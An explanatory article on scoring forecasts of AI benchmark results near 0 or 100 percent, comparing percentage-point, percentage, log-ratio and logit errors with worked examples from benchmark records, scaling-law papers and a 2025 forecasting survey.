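# Measuring forecast error for benchmark scores near 0 or 100 percent

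## What a backtest of benchmark scores measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Laboratories run each new model on many of the same benchmarks, so forecasters can extrapolate from past scores to estimate what later models will score. A backtest checks a forecasting method by giving it only the scores available on some earlier date, then comparing its forecasts with the scores that came later.

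That comparison needs a measure of error, and choosing one is awkward because scores are bounded at 0 and 100 percent. Near either end, there is little room for a forecast to be wrong in percentage points, so even a method with no insight can have a very small average error.

### How a score arises

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that PhD experts get 65 percent of the questions right, while skilled non-experts get 34 percent right even with web access. The best score on the page is 96.3 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or roughly seven wrong answers.

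Other benchmarks use tasks instead of questions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out at a computer's command line, and each attempt passes or fails a suite of automatic tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, lists three repeats for this benchmark, so a score is based on 198 attempts at 66 tasks. The same document includes a benchmark that rates models by pairwise comparison, using the Elo system from chess. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they avoid the problem with bounded scores.

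The floor is the score that guessing or doing nothing would earn. A GPQA question has four answer options, so the floor is 25 percent. MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, has a floor of 10 percent, and Terminal-Bench has a floor of practically 0. The ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice. It is 100 percent if every question is sound, but faulty questions can lower it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), for example, reports flawed tests in that benchmark, a set of 500 coding tasks.

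### The frontier score over time

Forecasters mostly care about the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. It is a running maximum, so it never falls. *GPQA Diamond*, a list of developer-reported scores in the directory There's AI For That, gives the record as 93.2 percent in December 2025, 93.8 and then 94.3 percent in February 2026, and 94.4 percent in March. Two strong models followed in April with 94.2 and 93.6 percent, which did not raise the record. By September it was 96.0 percent, according to the score tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The record therefore rose 2.8 points in nine months, or five to six questions.

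Scores can change much faster lower on the scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. A typical series therefore starts near the floor, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens near the ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates strong models.

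A benchmark whose scores have gone flat may not be saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. This matters to forecasters because a series stuck at 40 percent still has 60 points of room above it, and a jump would produce a very large forecast error.

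Some jumps in benchmark scores come from changes in how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scores 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the task) and 99.9 percent only with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. If a series of scores switches from the first harness to the second, the switch adds about 37 points that a forecaster could not have predicted from earlier scores. A backtest should keep the set-up the same where possible and record any changes.

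### The sigmoid and the logit

The usual model for this slow-fast-slow shape is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a floor and a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

score at time t = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the date at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The horizontal axis can also be ability instead of time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits logistic curves that link a model's general ability to its expected score on each benchmark. It notes that near 0 and 100 percent, a wide range of abilities corresponds to a similar score. For example, two models of quite different ability can both score 98 percent.

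The logit undoes the curve. For a score p, written as a proportion between 0 and 1, the odds are p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 is k(t − m), a straight line in time, so steady progress has the same slope at every score.

| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Logit | Points gained by one more logit |
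|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.00 | 23.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 11.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 6.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 0.06 |

In the last column, equal steps on the logit scale become smaller and smaller steps in percentage points, because the slope of the curve is p(1 − p) per logit. The slope is 25 points per logit at 50 percent, 4.75 at 95 percent, and 0.1 at 99.9 percent. Scores below 50 percent mirror those above. The logit of 10 percent is −2.20, for example, and the steps shrink in the same way near 0 percent. At exactly 0 or 100 percent, the logit is infinite.

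On this scale the GPQA record looks less flat. With 0 and 100 percent as the ends, the rise from 93.2 to 96.0 is a gain of 0.56 logits, which would take a score of 50 percent to about 64. But models may not have made 14 points' worth of progress in those nine months. Treating these gains as equal assumes that halving the wrong answers is about as big an achievement at 4 percent wrong as at 8 percent, and the few questions still missed may be unusually hard or faulty.

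### One forecast origin, then many

The simplest backtest has one forecast origin, the date after which the tester hides the data from the method. To test a straight-line extrapolation, someone might choose the end of 2024 as the origin, fit a line to frontier scores up to then, and compare the line's value for mid-2025 with the actual frontier score. The horizon is the time between the origin and the target date, here six months. Both the method and the choice of method must rely only on information available at the origin, so a forecaster who tries five curves and keeps the one that best matches the hidden data has not run a backtest.

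A single origin yields only one error per benchmark and horizon, and that error may depend heavily on luck. With a moving origin, the tester gets more errors by repeating the forecast from a series of dates, each time refitting the method to what was known by then and forecasting the same distance ahead.

Forecast origins that are close together add less evidence than origins further apart, because the frontier may not have moved between them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. In a backtest with monthly origins in that year, a forecast of "no change" would have succeeded repeatedly because GPT-4 was still in the lead.

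Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent, and its frontier score starts at 50 percent and rises by one logit every half-year. The first six scores, rounded, are 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99. Two crude methods forecast the score half a year ahead. One extends the straight line through the last two scores, capping the forecast at 100, and the other repeats the latest score.

| Origin | Latest score | Outcome | Straight line | Error | No change | Error |
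|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 73 | 88 | 96 | +8 | 73 | −15 |
| Month 12 | 88 | 95 | 100 | +5 | 88 | −7 |
| Month 18 | 95 | 98 | 100 | +2 | 95 | −3 |
| Month 24 | 98 | 99 | 100 | +1 | 98 | −1 |

Each error is the forecast score minus the actual score, in percentage points. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

### Averaging the errors

Two summaries are standard. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and takes the average. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. For n errors e₁ to eₙ:

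MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

For the straight line, the MAE is (8 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 4.0 points and the RMSE is √(94/4), or 4.8 points. The no-change method has an MAE of 6.5 and an RMSE of 8.4. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors are the same size. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a tester who thinks one error of 8 points is worse than two errors of 4 should prefer the RMSE. The choice also affects what a forecaster should report, because the median of the possible scores minimises the expected absolute error, while the mean minimises the expected squared error. Near a ceiling, scores can fall further than they can rise, which tends to pull the mean below the median.

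Both methods' errors shrink over the months, but neither method gets better at forecasting. The no-change method misses the same one-logit advance every time (before rounding), yet its error falls from 15 points to 1. The straight line forecasts a perfect score at three origins in a row, and its error is smaller each time. By month 24, both methods have an error of one point, although one forecasts no progress and the other forecasts a perfect score.

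This also affects the averages. Half of the straight line's total absolute error comes from the first origin. If the tester added ten more origins after month 24, with the frontier rising from 99 towards 100, both MAEs would drop to 2 points or less. A low MAE can therefore mean that the method is good, or that at many of the origins the score had little room left to rise.

### Benchmarks close to their ceilings in late 2026

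By late 2026, top scores on many benchmarks were near 100 percent. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract visual puzzles. It scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software through known vulnerabilities. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding set with the flawed tests, had reached 93.9 percent by April, and one of the benchmark's creators called it saturated in a discussion mirrored on Brian Lovin's website. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation high or very high on 29 of 60 language benchmarks, using a statistical index of how tightly the top scores cluster.

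Other benchmarks still had plenty of room for higher scores. The best scores in OpenAI's table were 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and, by Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional and research work on which the best model scored 12 percent. Replacing a benchmark's tasks can also give scores room to rise again. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent on a fresh version of ExploitBench built from 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

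*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes developers moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, as models approached the older benchmark's ceiling. Once developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark, a backtest has less data to use, probably in the range near the ceiling where a point of error is hardest to interpret.

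### Two misses of four points

Suppose one forecast is 54 percent and the outcome is 50, while another is 99 percent and the outcome is 95. Both forecasts are 4 points too high, so they contribute equally to the MAE and the RMSE, but they may not be equally bad.

Suppose one forecast is 54 percent for a model that scores 50, and another is 99 percent for a model that scores 95. The errors are equal for someone who only wants to know how many tasks out of 100 a model will complete, because both forecasts are four tasks too high. They differ for someone who has to plan around the failures, since the first forecast predicted 46 failures in 100 when there were 50, and the second predicted 1 when there were 5. The errors also represent different amounts of time. If the frontier climbs by one logit every half-year, as on the made-up benchmark, it takes about one month to get from 50 to 54 percent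 and about ten months to get from 95 to 99.

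## Why percentage errors and log ratios fail near the ends of the scale

The usual way to compare misses of different sizes is to divide each error by the outcome. A miss of 4 matters more for a shop that sells 50 units than for one that sells 5,000. Two measures of this kind are common. For a forecast f and an outcome y:

absolute percentage error = 100% × |f − y| / y

log accuracy ratio = ln(f / y)

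If the forecast is 1,100 sales and the outcome is 1,000, the percentage error is 10 percent and the log ratio is +0.095. Neither number has units, so a forecaster can average results across different products. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) calls the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) perhaps the most widely used unit-free measure, but restricts it to ratio-scaled data, meaning quantities with a true zero. A benchmark score has two true zeros, one where no answers are right and one where no answers are wrong.

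Percentage errors and log ratios suit quantities that can grow without limit, such as sales or the computing power used to train a model, because forecast errors tend to grow with the quantity. Tofallis (2015) writes in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that relative accuracy is particularly relevant when the scatter in the data grows with the value. Benchmark scores don't meet this condition in the upper half of the scale, where the room for scatter shrinks as scores approach 100 percent.

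Tofallis prefers the log ratio to the percentage error because MAPE favours methods that forecast too low. A low forecast can be wrong by at most 100 percent of the outcome, while a high one has no such limit. With the log ratio, forecasts of double and half the outcome have errors of the same size, +0.693 and −0.693.

### Accuracy or error rate

Suppose a forecast is 98 percent accuracy and the outcome is 99. The percentage error is 1/99, or about 1 percent. If the tester scores the error rate (the share of wrong answers) instead, the forecast was 2 percent and the outcome was 1, so the percentage error is 100 percent. Neither formula determines whether to score accuracy or the error rate.

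| Forecast | Outcome | Percentage error on accuracy | Percentage error on error rate | Log ratio on accuracy | Log ratio on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 99 | 1.0% | 100% | −0.010 | +0.693 |
| 51 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0% | +0.693 | −0.010 |

The size of the disagreement follows from the formula. The gap |f − y| is the same on both sides, so only the divisor changes:

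percentage error on error rate = percentage error on accuracy × y / (1 − y)

The multiplier is the odds of the outcome, which are 99 at 99 percent.

Switching from accuracy to error rate multiplies the percentage errors of all forecasts of one outcome by the same factor, so it can't change which forecast has the smallest percentage error, but it can change comparisons between benchmarks and averages over them. With log ratios, switching can reverse the order of the forecasts even for a single outcome. Suppose the forecasts are 98 and 99.9 and the outcome is 99. On accuracy, the log ratios are −0.010 and +0.009, so 99.9 is slightly closer. On the error rate, they are +0.693 and −2.303, so 98 is much closer.

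Whether the tester scores accuracy or the error rate also affects what a forecaster should report. Suppose the next score is equally likely to be 96 or 99. To minimise expected percentage error on the error rate, the forecaster should report 99, which has an expected error of 37.5 percent, compared with 150 percent for 96. On accuracy, 96 is marginally better. MAPE's bias towards low forecasts applies in both cases, but a low forecast of the error rate is a high forecast of the score. Squared log ratios remove that bias, but the best forecast still depends on which quantity the tester scores. It is 98 for the error rate and about 97.5 for accuracy.

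### Scores at or near zero

Accuracy on a hard new benchmark is close to 0, so a small miss produces a large percentage error. If the forecast is 3 percent and the outcome is 1 percent, the miss is only 2 percentage points, but the percentage error is 200 percent.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report errors in points and in percent for twelve benchmarks. They fitted curves to lower-compute training runs and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. On LBPP, a coding benchmark, their power law had an average error of 1.54 points, or 13.4 percent of accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average error was larger in points, at 1.86, but was only 2.4 percent of accuracy.

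These figures imply that the larger models scored around 11 or 12 percent on LBPP and 78 or 79 percent on ARC-Easy. Dividing the forecast errors by the models' error rates instead of their scores would give roughly 1.7 percent for LBPP and 8.7 percent for ARC-Easy. Doing this for all twelve benchmarks moves LBPP from the worst forecast to the second best.

When the outcome is exactly zero, the percentage error divides by zero and the log ratio is undefined. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that this happens with ordinary business data, such as monthly sales of a lubricant that nobody buys in some months. Several standard measures are infinite or undefined on the paper's examples, and dividing by numbers close to zero gives very large values. Benchmarks have this problem at both ends of the scale. A new benchmark may start at 0 percent, and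 GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench leaves an error rate of zero. Dropping the undefined cases excludes the benchmarks on which progress has not started or has finished.

### The model ladder study

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) made prominent use of relative error on accuracy in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They wanted to predict how well a large language model would do on a task before anyone trained it. Their "ladder" was 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with four amounts of training data for each size. The targets were two much larger models with about 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the two targets.

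Bhagia and colleagues forecast the targets' accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks in two steps. They first used a curve to predict task loss from model size and the amount of training data. Task loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. They then used a sigmoid to convert the predicted task loss into accuracy. They fitted both curves to the ladder.

On four tasks, the forecasts were within about 2 points for both targets. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 points for the larger, or 5.9 and 6.1 percent of accuracy. The table shows the results for the larger target, with the last column recomputed from the rounded scores.

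| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Percentage error on accuracy | Percentage error on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 | 17.5% | 30.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 | 11.4% | 78.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
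| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

ARC-Challenge has the worst forecast when percentage error is computed on accuracy, but ARC-Easy has by far the worst when it is computed on the error rate. The ARC-Easy forecast implied 22.8 wrong answers per 100, and the model gave 12.8. OpenBookQA drops from third worst to fifth, and HellaSwag rises from sixth to fourth. The average percentage error rises from 6.1 to 19 percent, and ARC-Easy accounts for half of the summed error.

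Whether percentage error is measured on accuracy or on the error rate also changes which forecasting method looks better. Bhagia and colleagues tried a one-step method that predicts accuracy directly from model size and data, and published its percentage errors on accuracy. Multiplying each of these by the observed accuracy divided by the observed error rate gives the percentage error on the error rate.

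| Target | Method | Average percentage error on accuracy | Average percentage error on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Two-step | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | One-step | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| 13 billion parameters | Two-step | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| 13 billion parameters | One-step | 7.1% | 17.8% |

For both targets, a tester choosing by average percentage error would pick the two-step method when measuring accuracy and the one-step method when measuring the error rate. Most of the reversal comes from ARC-Easy, where the one-step forecasts were closer and the low error rate makes the percentage difference larger. The margins are small, and Bhagia and colleagues had other reasons to prefer two steps. They cared most about MMLU, where the two-step method is better on both measures, and the one-step fit failed on CommonsenseQA.

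Bhagia and colleagues took their error formula from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024). *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* applied the formula to the error rate. It forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks with a relative error between 0.05 and 2.9 percent, depending on the training data. For HellaSwag alone, the relative error was between 26 and 82 percent. That is much larger than the ladder's 2.5 percent on HellaSwag, partly because the divisor is different. The models and methods also differ, so we can't tell from the published percentages how much of the gap is due to the divisor.

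Researchers still divide by the score. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks and found that noisier tasks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. They divided the forecast error by the model's score, and the noise (how much the score varied late in training) by the average score. A low score inflates both ratios, so some of that correlation may come from dividing both by the score.

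### Choosing a side

Medical statisticians have the same problem. If a treatment cuts deaths from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, deaths fall by half while survivors increase by about 1 percent. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) recounts how Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, answered this in 1958. She said researchers should count deaths when a treatment helps, because it acts on people who would otherwise have died, and survivors when an exposure harms, because it acts on people who would otherwise have lived.

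A better model turns wrong answers into right ones, so the share of wrong answers is a reasonable way to describe progress on a mature benchmark. Percentage errors in that share work badly for forecasts on a new benchmark. If the forecast score is 1 percent and the actual score is 2 percent, the forecast share of wrong answers is 99 percent and the actual share is 98 percent. The error is then only about 1 percent, even though the score was twice the forecast.

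Choosing the divisor by the direction of the miss doesn't help much either. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes a measure that does this for medical risks, the switch relative risk. If a tester applied it to right answers, with the forecast as the baseline, the size of the error would be 0.5 for a forecast of 2 percent and an outcome of 1 percent, but 0.01 for a forecast of 1 percent and an outcome of 2 percent. Huitfeldt and colleagues justify the asymmetry by how treatments work in the body, but forecast errors have no comparable mechanism behind them.

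*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses a third divisor, −ln(y). It backtests forecasts of the share of mathematics problems a model solves, using models trained with less computation to predict the one trained with the most. Its measure is the relative error of −ln(pass rate), which equals the size of the log ratio divided by −ln(y). Near 100 percent, this is almost the same as the relative error in the error rate, so a forecast of 98 when the true score is 99 is a 101 percent error. Near zero, the same measure gives much smaller errors, and a forecast of 2 when the true score is 1 is only a 15 percent error. On grade-school problems with one attempt each, the relative error levelled off at about 10 percent once the fit included models within a factor of 100 of the target's computation. If the true pass rate were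 2 percent, a 10 percent error would mean a forecast of about 3.0 or 1.4 percent.

### What percentage points get right, and what they miss

An error measured in percentage points is the same size whether the forecast is of accuracy or of the error rate. Only the sign changes, since a forecast one point too low on accuracy is one point too high on the error rate. The economics of health inequality has a parallel result. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, show that for a bounded variable, relative measures can rank societies differently depending on whether the researcher looks at health attained or at the shortfall from full health. Some measures based on absolute differences, such as the variance, avoid this.

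Percentage-point errors also stay finite at 0 and 100, which makes them practical for hard benchmarks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use them to score forecasts based on small models that get almost nothing right. The small models received hints from a stronger model, which had the solution in its prompt and influenced each word they wrote. The researchers measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help and extrapolated to a large model with no help. The large model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A standard curve predicted a score 13 points too low, while the curve that used hints was within 3 points. The standard curve's error could be reported as 50 percent of the large model's accuracy or 18 percent of its error rate.

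Papers often write percentage points with a percent sign, so they can be mistaken for relative errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a "1.99% mean absolute error" in accuracy over 66 tasks, against 3.56% for logistic curves. Both figures are in percentage points, so they are not comparable with the ladder's 5.9 percent.

Percentage points are a weak measure of error near the ends of the scale because the error cannot exceed the room left. Once a frontier score reaches 98, any forecast between 98 and 100 will be within 2 points of the outcome. Similarly, when all models score zero, a forecast of zero has no error but is useless. Van Adrichem and colleagues left such cases out of their main comparison because the prediction was trivial.

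Hyndman and Koehler recommend dividing each error by the average error of a no-change forecast on the earlier data. This avoids most divisions by zero but doesn't account for how little room is left near the ends of the scale. On the made-up benchmark that rose from 50 to 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent, the average step was 12 points, so a forecast of 98 against an outcome of 99 has a scaled error of only 0.08, even though it implied twice as many failures as there were. The logit error, which is the log ratio on accuracy minus the log ratio on the error rate, is −0.70 for that forecast and only +0.04 for a forecast of 51 against an outcome of 50.

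## Computing errors on the logit scale

The logit error combines the log ratio on accuracy with the log ratio on the error rate, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them. For a forecast f and an outcome y:

logit error = logit(f) − logit(y)

Each logit is a difference of two logarithms, ln(p) − ln(1 − p). Writing both out and regrouping the terms gives:

logit error = ln(f / y) − ln((1 − f) / (1 − y))

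The first term is the log ratio of the accuracies, and the second is the log ratio of the error rates. For a forecast of 98 percent against an outcome of 99, the logit error is −0.010 − 0.693 = −0.703. Almost all of it comes from the error-rate term, because the two accuracies are nearly equal. Near 0 percent, almost all of it comes from the accuracy term, and around 50 percent the two terms contribute about equally.

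If the tester counts wrong answers instead of right ones, f becomes 1 − f and y becomes 1 − y. The two log ratios swap places, so the error changes sign but keeps its size. A forecast of 2 percent wrong answers against an outcome of 1 percent has a logit error of +0.703. Swapping the forecast and the outcome also changes only the sign, so the logit error doesn't share MAPE's bias towards low forecasts.

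### Reading the error as an odds ratio

The exponential of the logit error is the forecast odds divided by the actual odds. Since ln 2 is 0.69, an error of +0.69 means the forecast odds were twice the actual odds, and −0.69 means they were half. Errors of 1.10 and 2.30 correspond to factors of three and ten.

An odds ratio is different from a ratio of scores. If the forecast is 80 percent and the outcome is 66.7, the forecast odds are 4 right answers per wrong one and the actual odds are 2, so the logit error is +0.69, but the forecast score is only 1.2 times the actual score. Doubling the odds almost exactly halves the number of wrong answers when scores are close to 100 percent, and almost exactly doubles the number of right answers when they are close to 0.

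For small errors, there is a shortcut from points to logits, where p is halfway between the forecast and the outcome:

logit error ≈ (f − y) / (p(1 − p))

A forecast of 54 percent against an outcome of 50 percent has an error of 0.16 logits, whether computed exactly or with the shortcut. The shortcut is less accurate for large misses near 0 or 100 percent. For a forecast of 99 percent against an outcome of 95 percent, it gives 1.37 logits, while the exact figure is 1.65.

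### Errors in the rate of progress

A logit error can also show how wrong a forecaster was about the speed of progress. Suppose the logit of the frontier score rises by r per year, and a forecaster who knows the starting score expects it to rise by r̂ per year. After t years:

logit error = t × (r̂ − r)

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) derive the equivalent result for epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Case counts in an outbreak grow roughly exponentially, so the error in the logarithm of the count equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed.

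Equal errors about the speed of progress can produce unequal errors in percentage points. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 80 percent and gains one logit in a year, which takes it to 91.6. A forecaster who expected no progress is 11.6 points too low. One who expected a gain of two logits forecasts 96.7 and is only 5.1 points too high, although both were wrong about the speed by one logit per year. Above 50 percent, the same error in speed therefore produces a smaller error in points when the forecaster expects too much progress than when they expect too little. Below 50 percent the reverse is often true, as Bosse and colleagues show for case counts.

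### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Of those who reported experience in AI, most had five years or less. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

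Four of the benchmarks have percentage scores: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions), and OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop). The table compares the median forecast with the outcome for each.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Log ratio on accuracy | Log ratio on error rate | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
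| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 | +0.084 | −0.465 | +0.55 |
| Cybench | 62 | 82 | −20.0 | −0.280 | +0.747 | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 | −0.191 | +0.378 | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 | −0.017 | +0.012 | −0.03 |

The OSWorld miss is almost twice as large as the SWE-bench miss in points, but they are practically the same size in logits, with the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.75 for both. This is because one logit equals about 22 points between the OSWorld forecast and its outcome, but only about 13 points in the SWE-bench range, where scores are higher. The Cybench forecast has the largest error on both scales, with the odds wrong by a factor of 2.8, and the FrontierMath forecast has the smallest.

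The survey's fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, has no logit error because its scores can exceed 1, where the logit is undefined. It measures machine learning research on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13.

Comparing the forecasts with the scores at the time of the survey shows how much progress the forecasters expected. For SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, the table starts from the scores of o3, an OpenAI model announced while the survey was open.

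| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast gain in logits | Actual gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench | 35 | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The median forecaster expected about one logit of progress on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. SWE-bench Verified gained half that much, and Cybench gained about twice that much. Based on some respondents' rationales, Epoch AI suggests that many didn't extrapolate the Cybench trend and expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. For SWE-bench Verified, some expected labs to optimise for the benchmark, and some argued that scores usually saturate quickly once they start to rise steeply.

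The SWE-bench Verified forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* was also too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario forecast a rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. The error was +10.5 percentage points, or +0.66 logits. The predicted gain was 0.79 logits, about six times the actual gain of 0.13.

Some of the survey figures are uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld outcome of 66.3 and later changed it to 72.6. With the earlier figure, the miss would have been −6.3 points, or −0.27 logits, which is about half the SWE-bench miss in logits. OSWorld also changed during the year, when a July update altered most of its tasks.

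The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combines two groups with different information. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was around 30 percent below the outcome and the later group's was around 10 percent above it, so the combined median was closer than either. The starting score of 24 also came from OpenAI's evaluation, while Epoch AI's evaluations determined the outcome. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7, which is 0.32 logits below the starting score. That gap between two evaluations of one model is about ten times the forecast error. Sampling error adds uncertainty to all four results.

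### Mean error, RMSE and bias in logits

The usual averages work in logits as they do in points. The tester converts each forecast and outcome to logits, subtracts, and then averages the errors. The mean signed error, or bias, keeps the plus and minus signs, so it shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. For the four survey results:

| Summary | Points | Logits | Exponential of the logit figure |
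|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 10.1 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| RMSE | 12.3 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Mean signed error | −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.76 |

The last column converts the logit figures back into odds. A mean absolute error of 0.54 means that the forecast odds were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.72. The mean signed error, or bias, means that the geometric mean of the ratio of forecast odds to actual odds was about three quarters. This error can be small even when every forecast is poor, because high and low misses cancel out, so it should be reported with one of the other two measures.

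Switching to logits gives SWE-bench Verified more weight. The benchmark accounts for 18 percent of the total absolute error in percentage points and 25 percent in logits. Its forecast was also the only one that was too high, so when signed errors are added, it offsets about a fifth of the underestimates in percentage points and a third in logits.

The order of the steps affects the result. Averaging the four forecasts and the four outcomes first, then taking the logit error of the two averages, gives −0.29 instead of −0.27. The difference is small here because none of the scores is close to 0 or 100.

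A useful baseline for these averages is a no-change forecast, which repeats the starting scores in the table of gains. Its mean absolute error would have been 30.3 points, or 1.38 logits. The median forecasts had about a third of that error in points and about two fifths in logits, so they clearly beat the baseline on both scales.

### Why a median survives the conversion and a mean does not

The logit always rises as the score rises, so converting a set of scores to logits keeps them in the same order, and the middle score becomes the middle logit. If a forecaster thinks the frontier score is equally likely to end up above or below 90 percent, that is the same as thinking its logit is equally likely to end up above or below 2.20.

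The mean depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, and the logit changes those distances. Suppose the next score is equally likely to be 80, 90 or 99 percent. The median corresponds to 90 percent on both scales. The mean score is 89.7 percent, but the mean of the three logits is 2.73, which corresponds to a score of 93.9 percent. The 99 pulls the mean up much more in logits, because it is 2.4 logits above 90 while 80 is only 0.8 below.

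SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* explains that converting a transformed forecast back to the original scale gives a median, the best forecast under absolute error. A tester who uses absolute error can therefore switch between points and logits without changing what the forecaster should report. With squared error, switching from points to logits changes the best forecast from 89.7 to 93.9 in the example above.

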